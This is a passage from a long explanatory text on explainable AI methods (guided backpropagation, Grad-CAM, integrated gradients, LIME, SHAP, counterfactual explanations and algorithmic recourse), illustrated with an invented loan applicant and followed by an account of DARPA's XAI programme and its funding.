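The pictures are much sharper than the ones from plain gradients. But the numbers are no longer a gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and the extra condition removes signals from anything that lowers the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small network in which this goes wrong:

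f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and it falls to 0.5 if x₂ rises to 1.5. But guided backpropagation gives x₂ an attribution of zero, because the signal that reaches it is negative. If x₂ were the number of missed payments, the explanation would leave out the only feature that can hurt the applicant. Later tests raised more basic doubts about whether the sharp pictures reflect what a network has learned.

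### Grad-CAM

Another weakness of guided backpropagation is that, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" looks almost the same as its map for "dog". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies a set of pattern detectors across the whole image, and each detector produces a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. In the last such layer, the grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks mentioned in the paper, and the patterns are things like parts of objects.

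Grad-CAM first works out how much each detector matters for the class:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

Here y is the score for the class, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of the k-th detector's grid, and Z is the number of cells. The weight αₖ is therefore the average gradient over that grid. The method then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

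L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)), summed over all detectors k

Suppose that for "cat" a whisker detector has a weight of 2 and a floppy-ear detector has a weight of −1. In a cell where the whisker detector reads 3 and the ear detector reads 1, the total is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. In a cell over the dog's head, where the whisker detector reads 0 and the ear detector reads 4, the total is −4, so the cell stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the coarse map to the size of the photograph, and can also multiply it by the guided backpropagation map to restore the fine detail.

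In a test of whether people could tell the classes apart, 43 crowd workers saw such maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and said which of the two each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with the combined map and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also compared their maps with the result of covering parts of the image. The rank correlation was weak for both Grad-CAM (0.254) and the combined map (0.261), but higher than for the earlier methods in the comparison, including guided backpropagation alone (0.168).

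Grad-CAM's developers said they wanted to help people place the right amount of trust in a network and understand its failures. In one demonstration, they trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results of an image search for each. In those images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network, which had a test accuracy of 82%, was mistaking female doctors for nurses. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses without enlarging the training set, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test. They used explanations as a developer would, to find a fault in the model, and they needed many explanations rather than one.

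### Where the gradient is zero

A gradient measures sensitivity, or how much a small change in an input would change the model's output. Someone who asks why she was turned down may want an attribution, which gives each feature a share of the result and can be completely different. Hegazy warns in *Deep Learning Interpretability* that a sensitivity map used to answer a question about attribution looks plausible but is wrong.

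Sundararajan and colleagues show the difference with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 its value is 1 and its gradient is 0. For example, x could be an applicant's income in units of €50,000, scored by a lender who ignores any income above €50,000. A small raise would not change the score of an applicant who earns €100,000, so a gradient map would give her income no importance, even though her income is the only reason her score is 1 and not 0.

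Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the values of feature i in each. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average gradient for feature i between them. Multiplying this average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the change in the feature, gives the feature's share of the output.

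In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is therefore (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole output.

A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two gradients are 1 and the other three are 0, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to come within 5% of the integral.

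The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, allows a simple check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues say it matters most when people use the model's score as a number. Their example, a model that sets insurance premiums from people's credit features, is the closest they come to the lender's situation. Otherwise they write about debugging networks and giving users such as doctors a rationale for a recommendation. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer required, their method showed that the name "charles" was pushing the network towards "yes or no".

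Sundararajan, Taly and Yan derived integrated gradients from axioms because they could find no satisfactory way to test attributions by experiment. If a map looks wrong, the method may be at fault, or the map may accurately reflect a bad model. One axiom is that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same attributions. That seems reasonable if one wants to know how the output depends on the input. But it also means that integrated gradients cannot reveal how a network computes its output, because a network that computes the same output differently would receive the same attributions.

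*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy a certain set of axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, according to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023). Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proves uniqueness under four different sets of axioms.

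None of the proofs establishes which baseline a lender should use. A black image is a fairly natural choice for a photograph, but there is no obvious equivalent for a person. If the baseline for the refused applicant is an empty file, with no income, no years in the job and no missed payments, integrated gradients gives 15, 2 and −10, the same points as in the original calculation. A different baseline gives different points, as the Shapley calculation below shows.

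### LIME

The gradient methods need access to the network's internals. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works for any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) because they thought people would not use a model they did not trust, and should not trust one merely because it scored well in testing.

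They begin by dividing the input into parts that a person can understand. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels. The explanation will refer only to these parts, even if the model uses features that nobody could make sense of. LIME then proceeds as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
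2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which parts are on or off, with the closest copies counting most.
5. Report the linear model's largest weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

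Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears as z, in the form that the complex model f accepts, and as z′, a list of ones and zeros for the parts that are on and off. The squared term measures how far g's prediction is from f's. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to infinity if g uses more than K parts, to keep the explanation short. They used ten patches in one image example and six words in one of their user studies.

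The weight for proximity is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original input, D is a measure of the distance between the two, and σ is a width that the user chooses. A copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance has about 0.02, so it hardly counts.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by applying it to classifiers simple enough that they knew which words each one used. These were logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but complicated models have no list of correct words to compare with.

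"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, describes two cases in which the method must fail. If a model calls any sepia-toned photograph "retro", no patch of the image explains the prediction. A linear explanation also cannot be faithful to a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input. For the second case, the paper suggests measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies of the input and showing the user the result. This would partly provide the measure of confidence in each explanation that a refused applicant needs, but it covers only the copies that LIME has made, which may not resemble real applicants.

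### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known demonstration of LIME uses a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues made bad on purpose. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies with only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of which animal was shown.

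They then showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Afterwards they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted patches of snow for the misclassified husky, and answered again.

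| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. The students also saw the same photographs twice, and no comparison group took a second look without the explanations. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to have produced a rise as large as 12 to 25. The test case was unusually favourable, however, because the classifier had one glaring fault involving a visible part of the picture, and the students knew what sort of fault to look for.

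In a second, less contrived example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in an old collection of online discussions. It correctly classified 94% of the posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects.

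### SHAP and the Shapley value

The weights in LIME depend on choices, such as the width σ, that Ribeiro and colleagues did not derive from any principle. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tried to remove some of this freedom. They observe that the most accurate models are often hard even for experts to interpret, and that researchers had proposed many ways of explaining them without making clear when to prefer one over another. They show that six of these methods, including LIME, have the same form. Each starts from a base value and adds one number per feature to reach or approximate the model's output.

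Lundberg and Lee then ask which numbers one should add, and take the answer from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The rule imagines the members joining one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. In SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) the features are the members and the model's output is the winnings:

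φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The vertical bars stand for the number of features in a set, and n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n, with 0! = 1. The last bracket is what feature i adds when one already knows the features in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

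A model usually cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average output expected when only the features in S are known. When S is empty, f(S) is the average output over everyone, which serves as the base value.

They require three properties of the contributions:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the contributions add up exactly to the model's output.
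- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution must not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties, a result that Lundberg and Lee adapt from a 1985 proof. The values are unique only for a given way of representing missing features. The proof does not determine which way to use, so someone still has to decide, for example, how to calculate a prediction without knowing a person's income.

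An example from their paper shows why the order matters. A sickness score is 0 for a patient with neither a fever nor a cough, 5 with only one of them, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, adding the fever first raises the score by 5, and adding the cough then lowers it by 3. In the opposite order, the cough raises it by 5 and the fever lowers it by 3. Each symptom's average contribution is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two contributions add up to the score of 2.

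LIME can give a different answer here. With a very small σ, it counts only the patient and the copies that lack one symptom. Removing either symptom raises the score by 3, so LIME assigns each a weight close to −3. With a σ so large that all four combinations count equally, it assigns each +1, as SHAP does. The weights are closer to sensitivity when σ is small and to attribution when it is large, so a user who picks σ is also choosing between the two, perhaps without knowing it.

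Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for a patient's score, and another 52 to divide a prize among three men, where the prize equalled the highest score any of them got. In both cases, SHAP matched people's answers much better than the alternatives did. Because the participants knew exactly how the scores came about, the study tested whether people find the division of credit reasonable. It could not test whether SHAP correctly describes a model that nobody understands.

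Like the Shapley rule, integrated gradients comes from the economics of sharing costs, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley rule gives each feature one half, because neither can raise the output above zero alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result to the other somewhat subjective. A lender who scored people by the weaker of two qualities could therefore report either result and cite a theorem to support it.

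### The refused applicant's Shapley values

The applicant refused by the invented lender has an income of €30,000, one year in her job, one missed payment and a score of 7. Suppose applicants average an income of €40,000, five years in the job and 0.5 missed payments. The average score is then 0.5 × 40 + 2 × 5 − 10 × 0.5 = 25.

SHAP measures the contribution of years in the job by replacing the average applicant's five years with this applicant's one year, for every combination of the other two features.

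| Features already set to her values | Score with five years | Score with one year | Change | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 17 | −8 | 1/3 |
| Income | 20 | 12 | −8 | 1/6 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 12 | −8 | 1/6 |
| Income and missed payments | 15 | 7 | −8 | 1/3 |

The change is −8 every time, so the weighted average is −8 too. This is what happens with any linear model if one treats the features as independent of each other. The Shapley value is then simply the weight multiplied by the person's distance from the average:

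| Feature | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 40 | 0.5 × (30 − 40) | −5 |
| Years in job | 1 | 5 | 2 × (1 − 5) | −8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −10 × (1 − 0.5) | −5 |
| **Total** | | | 7 − 25 | **−18** |

In the original calculation, she gained points for her income and her year in the job, and only the missed payment counted against her. Measured against the average applicant, all three count against her, and her short time in the job counts most. Both accounts are arithmetically correct answers to different questions, but an applicant who received only one would have no way of knowing that.

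The choice of method hardly matters for this formula. Integrated gradients, with the average applicant as its baseline, also gives −5, −8 and −5. LIME would too, if it switched a feature off by substituting the average value and had no limit on the length of the explanation. The methods give different results when the model is non-linear, which is when the lender needs them. Correlated features also complicate the attribution. If people who are new in their jobs tend to earn less, then learning that she has been in hers for one year lowers the income one would expect her to have, and part of the negative contribution of her low income is attributed to her short time in the job instead.

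Three features make eight combinations, which one can work through by hand. Thirty features make more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore propose Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It follows LIME's procedure of altered copies and a weighted linear fit, but drops the penalty for complexity and replaces LIME's proximity weight with

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

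where M is the number of features, s is the number that are switched on, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. If s is 0 or M the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to match the model exactly for the base value and for the actual person. With this weight the linear fit yields the Shapley values, so SHAP, at least in this version, is LIME with a different rule for weighting the copies.

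### Reasons for one person without a new model

Three of the six methods (gradient maps, guided backpropagation and LIME) appeared before the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016. None of the papers that introduced the six presents the regulation as its motive, but the methods were very well suited to a controller who had to account for individual decisions.

The controller could use these methods without changing its model. Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM, required developers to redesign and retrain the network, which raised the classification error from 30.38% to 33.40% in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues. Grad-CAM left the network and its accuracy unchanged, and the other five methods also work on a finished model. The controller can use LIME and Kernel SHAP without knowing how the model works inside. A bank that buys its scores from another company could use them, provided that it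 can submit a few thousand altered applications and read the results. Speed was not a major obstacle either. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a model made up of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, although a large image network took about ten minutes.

The output also suited a demand for reasons in individual cases, because each of these methods explains one prediction at a time. For the loan, the output would be a short list of familiar features with a number beside each, which the lender could print in the refusal letter.

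Such a list of contributions omits the weights, which Germany's highest civil court had allowed SCHUFA to withhold as trade secrets, but an applicant can work them out if the formula is linear. If she learns that having one year in her job instead of the average five lowered her score by 8 points, she can divide 8 by the four-year difference to get the weight, 2 points per year. With a neural network, the same division would tell her only about her own case.

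She could not learn from the list how to get the loan. The contributions measure how far her score is from the average of 25, while the lender's threshold is 20. Years in the job is the largest item, but if she stayed until she had the average five years and nothing else changed, her score would be 15 and the lender would refuse her again.

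## Counterfactual explanations, a method designed around the regulation, 2017 to 2026

Unlike a list of SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant how her details would have had to differ for the lender to approve her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to serve the GDPR's aims. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued earlier that year that the regulation contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions.

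"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" (2017) still holds that the GDPR does not require explanations of individual decisions. But it argues that people need them anyway, and that controllers should offer counterfactuals for any automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human had a part in it. In its standard example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered her a loan if she had earned £45,000. This tells her how her income affected the result, but almost nothing about how the model works. A lender using a neural network can therefore give this kind of explanation without explaining the network or revealing much of a trade secret. The Court of Justice suggested a similar form of explanation in 2025.

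Anyone with access to the model can also check a counterfactual easily, by entering the altered details and seeing whether the decision changes. Approximations like LIME's are not guaranteed to hold for inputs further from the one being explained. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a curve of one variable, looking for an input that gives an output of −10 or less. According to a straight line fitted at the starting point, an input of −2.5 would work, but the curve's actual output there is 91.5. A counterfactual search returns an input of 2.15, which works.

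Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, add an argument from philosophy and the social sciences, where research suggests that people who ask "why" want to know why one outcome happened instead of another. They compare local approximations to scientific models, which help experts who know where the model fails but can mislead everyone else.

### Searching for the nearest approval

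A developer trains a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data. They look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x is the person's real data and y′ is the output she wants. The first term is a penalty for missing that output, and d is the distance between the altered data and the real data. λ sets how heavily a miss counts. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ and tries again, until the output is close enough to y′.

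Suppose the search for the invented lender, whose threshold is 20, may change only income and counts €12,000 as one unit of distance. With λ = 0.1, the best income is about €54,300 (a score of 19.2). With λ = 1, it is about €55,800 (a score of 19.9). As λ grows, the best income approaches €56,000.

As a first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale, and makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences rather than their squares favours answers that change only a few features.

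One of their examples shows how much this choice matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score in an entrance exam, using data known to produce a bias against black students. They then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. These are the answers for one black student whose prediction was below average:

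| Distance used | Earlier grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Real data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Without scaling, the search mostly changed the grade average, because grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores. For another student, it changed an average of 2.7 to 8.4. It also gave race values such as 0.3 and −1, although the data allow only 0 and 1. The researchers therefore ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closer answer.

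The last row shows that the network's prediction depends on race. The same network produced the answers for the three white students in the example, but those answers involve only the exam. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistical analysis is probably the better tool for finding bias.

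"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" also points out that computer scientists were already running almost the same search for another purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small for people to notice, that makes a network assign it to a different class. The changed image is also a counterfactual, but it is useless as an explanation because the altered input must be possible as well as close to the original.

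### Several true answers for one applicant

The refused applicant was 13 points short. The lender would have approved her in any of these cases:

- She earned €56,000.
- She had been in her job for seven and a half years.
- She had no missed payment and earned €36,000.

All three are equally true, and so are many combinations of them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that this holds in general, and divides counterfactuals into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous.

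The distance formula selects one of them, but the selection depends on the lender's other customers. Suppose the MAD is €12,000 for income and 0.5 for missed payments. (If more than half of the applicants had never missed a payment, the second figure would be zero and the formula would break down.)

| Change | Distance if the MAD for years in job is 2 | Distance if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by €26,000 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
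| 6.5 more years in job | 3.25 | 1.63 |
| No missed payment, income up by €6,000 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

If two lenders use the same model, the one whose customers change jobs at similar intervals would tell her to earn more, and the one whose customers vary more would tell her to stay in her job. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary. They would rather measure a change by how much money, effort or time it would take the applicant. However, that differs from person to person, and to find out, the lender would have to collect more information about her life, which they call a privacy disaster.

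SHAP also does not measure how hard it is to change each feature. Its largest value for this applicant was for her short time in the job, the one feature she cannot change any faster. She might find better-paid work within months, and if the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name, a letter might be enough to remove it.

US credit law requires something closer to the SHAP list. A lender must state its principal reasons for a refusal, in practice at most four. Barocas and colleagues quote official guidance that suggests naming the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average. If that average is taken over all applicants, the shortfalls in the invented formula are exactly the SHAP values. The lender would therefore write "length of employment", without having to say how long would be enough.

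According to Barocas and colleagues, a principal reason is meant to justify the decision, while a counterfactual is meant to advise the applicant on what to do next. But a counterfactual that focuses on what is easy to change might hide that the decision depended largely on something like race, and leave her believing that the outcome had been under her control.

### The lender decides which answer she sees

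Several counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision, so a company can choose the one that benefits it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that offers loans at several interest rates. It could tell the applicant how to qualify for the most profitable loan, and she might never learn that a cheaper one was within reach. The search for counterfactuals can also be manipulated. Wachter and colleagues start it from random values and expect different runs to produce different answers, so a lender could repeat it until it found one that suited it. Checking that answer against the model would not reveal the manipulation, because the answer would be true.

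Wachter and colleagues' remedy is to give people a diverse set of counterfactuals. This would help the applicant, but it could also give away the model. From the three answers above she can calculate that a year in the job is worth €4,000 of income and that a missed payment costs her €20,000. If she guesses that the formula is linear, she has the lender's whole rule:

income + €4,000 × years in job − €20,000 × missed payments must be at least €40,000

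Three counterfactual explanations would not reveal how a neural network works. Still, Barocas and colleagues expect companies that worry about secrecy, or about applicants gaming the system, to resist showing many of them. Wachter and colleagues themselves assume a reasonable limit on how many are given.

Barocas and colleagues would at least make lenders disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's, that would require lenders to act in the applicant's interest. Wachter and colleagues propose an interface through which applicants or independent auditors could request counterfactuals, so that the lender would not choose which ones they receive. This would require the lender to keep a copy of the model that made the decision.

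An applicant who goes to court may need that kind of access. In *Show Us the Data*, Grant and Wischik (2020) predict that claimants will demand proof that an explanation is true and eventually ask for the model's training data, compromising other people's privacy. A counterfactual should be less open to this demand than most explanations. The lender can prove that an income of €56,000 would have been enough just by running the old model again. The training data would matter if the applicant asked *why* the model requires that income, but a counterfactual doesn't try to answer that question.

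### Changes that nobody can make

If the missed payment really is the applicant's own, she cannot undo it, so the third answer is no use to her. Wachter and colleagues' basic search does not rule out such answers, as the law students' example shows.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build the restriction into the search. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs she can act on, such as income but not age. Their method looks for the cheapest action a:

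minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with data x. It can specify, for instance, that she cannot change her age, that she can gain a degree but not lose one, and that she can hold three credit cards but not half a card. The method produces a list of alternative actions, called a flipset. If no action works, the method proves it, and the person then knows that the model will refuse her for as long as the lender uses it. The earlier search could not prove that no action works, since failing to find a workable change does not show that there is none.

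Ustun and colleagues also use the method to audit whole models. On a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, they strengthened a training setting that makes a model rely on fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but some people lost all recourse. Among the rest, the median person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles of the population, up from 20. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted on a loan, and the researchers suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults.

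In a second audit, they left people under 35 out of the training data, because young adults are often missing from real credit data. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 66 percentiles under this model and 14 under a model trained on all ages.

The proof that no action exists works only for linear models. For a neural network, Ustun and colleagues suggest searching a local linear approximation like the one LIME builds. This search may find a change that works, but it cannot prove that none exists.

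### Side effects

The counterfactual "If you earned €56,000" assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose the applicant takes a new job at that salary. Her years in the job drop from one to zero, her score is 18, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed €60,000. If she stays where she is and waits for a raise, her income and her years in the job both increase, and after three more years €44,000 would be enough. The counterfactual is true of the model, but it gives the wrong salary for both of the ways she is likely to increase her income.

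Barocas and colleagues raise this objection with the same two features. They add that the applicant may not know that length of employment counts, because the explanation mentioned only income. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their flipsets and suggest listing the features that must not change.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated the problem. They concede that a change of career could undermine the advice, and reply that one can calculate counterfactuals for several simultaneous changes. They did not want to require causal models, which describe how a change in one feature affects the others, because accurate ones are very hard to build and to explain to the public. They also argue that treating features as independent makes sense when the purpose is to find mistakes in the data. This is true of a stranger's missed payment in the applicant's file, because deleting it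 has no effect on her income or her job, but the argument does not justify the advice about salary.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use causal reasoning to move from counterfactual explanations to interventions, meaning actions together with their consequences. This only helps if the consequences are known, so another 2020 paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, takes a probabilistic approach. For the invented lender, the causal knowledge needed is common knowledge: a new job resets the applicant's years in the current job. Such knowledge would be much harder to obtain with dozens of features.

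### Advice that expires

A raise or a new job takes time, and lenders routinely retrain their models. If this lender raised its threshold from 20 to 22 while the applicant was working towards €56,000, she would reach that income and still be 2 points short.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could either freeze the model for her or promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a certain period. Either would protect her completely, but the lender would have to honour old promises after its view of the risk had changed. Most later research has instead looked for *robust* recourse, meaning advice that would still work after a likely update to the model. For example, the lender might tell her to earn €60,000, which would also satisfy the higher threshold.

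Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this safety margin unfairly burdens applicants. Robust advice steers people towards the parts of the data where approvals clearly outnumber refusals. These tend to reflect how the majority behaves, so the advice is harder to follow, offers fewer alternatives and widens the gaps between groups. They attribute these problems to the usual definition of robustness, which assumes that the lender is free to adopt any plausible new model while the applicant bears all the risk.

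Ganesh and colleagues propose an alternative. Training usually yields many models that are about equally accurate but differ on individual cases, so a lender updating its model can choose one that keeps more of its earlier advice valid without giving up accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues prove that such selection helps, and they tested their claims in 7,020 simulated runs on 39 datasets. In each run, they trained a model on one half of the data, generated advice for the people it refused, and checked that advice against models trained on the other half.

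The advice can also stop working because people follow it. If thousands of applicants do so, their new data enter the next round of training and may change what the model learns. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which the updated model must accept everyone the old model would have accepted after they followed the advice, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed it.

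This research does not yet show that recourse works for real borrowers. Ganesh and colleagues' simulated applicants follow their instructions exactly. The researchers report a lack of relevant datasets, and one of the three they chose as especially suitable is a synthetic dataset they created themselves. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues asked for long-term records of what refused applicants did and which of them were later approved. A lender that keeps its old applications already has much of that information.

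## Who paid for the research, and how much of it the law caused, 2016 to 2024

The US Defense Department was funding research on explanations for soldiers and intelligence analysts while Wachter and colleagues were working on explanations for refused loan applicants. Its research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), announced a four-year programme on 10 August 2016 in a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016).

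DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of a software toolkit from the programme. The European Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and Goodman and Flaxman published the first version of their paper that June. These dates are only weak evidence that the programme was not a response to European law, because the European Parliament's committee had proposed a binding right to an explanation as early as 2013. DARPA's stated reasons are better evidence.

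### Explanations for the people who use the system

According to DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, "future warfighters" would need explanations to understand, appropriately trust and manage their machine partners. The call gives two examples of such users. An intelligence analyst must decide which recommendations to pursue from an algorithm that often raises false alarms. A test operator trying out a new autonomous system needs to know why it acts as it does to decide how to use it on later missions.

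DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the user as an expert in the subject matter but not in machine learning. A refused loan applicant does not use the lender's model and has no say in whether anyone relies on it. An analyst using such a system has to decide whether to trust a recommendation, while the applicant wants to know whether the lender treated her properly.

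Neither the technical part of the call nor the list of 51 questions and answers mentions a European law. DARPA told Congress in its budget papers that developers, users and senior leaders would have to feel confident enough in AI systems to deploy them. The call traces the problem to the success of machine learning. Early AI systems applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps. Researchers began turning these traces into explanations in the 1970s. The early systems were expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. The machine learning methods that replaced them worked better but left no readable trace.

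DARPA described three ways of making the newer systems explainable:

- Deep explanation: change how developers design or train a neural network, so that it learns features people can understand.
- Interpretable models: find better ways to learn models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules.
- Model induction: treat any finished model as a black box and infer an approximate, explainable model from its inputs and outputs. The call's example is LIME.

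Only model induction would suit a lender who wants to keep the model it already has. DARPA's call emphasised new or modified learning techniques, although the agency also accepted teams that wanted to explain existing ones. DARPA was therefore paying for more than methods like LIME and SHAP. Its programme also did not produce the best-known of these methods. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation, LIME and Grad-CAM had all appeared by 1 May 2017, the nominal starting date given in the call.

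In its call, DARPA also asserted an "inherent tension" between a model's performance and its explainability, a trade-off that Rudin calls a myth. The programme's slides illustrate this with a chart on which deep learning performs best and is the least explainable, while decision trees perform worst and are the most explainable. The chart is labelled "notional", so it shows what DARPA assumed rather than measured data.

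### What DARPA spent

DARPA expected to hire 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, for roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and one more team to work on the psychology of explanation. The builders alone would cost between $6.4 million and $24 million a year. One contractor, Charles River Analytics, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or close to $2 million a year, which is at the top of the range for one team. It shared the work with Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and a smaller company.

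The yearly totals come from two consecutive DARPA budget documents, both titled *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, one from February 2018 and the other from 2019.

| US fiscal year | Explainable AI programme | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.1 million | Past year |
| 2018 | $17.4 million | Past year |
| 2019 | $18.8 million | Current year |
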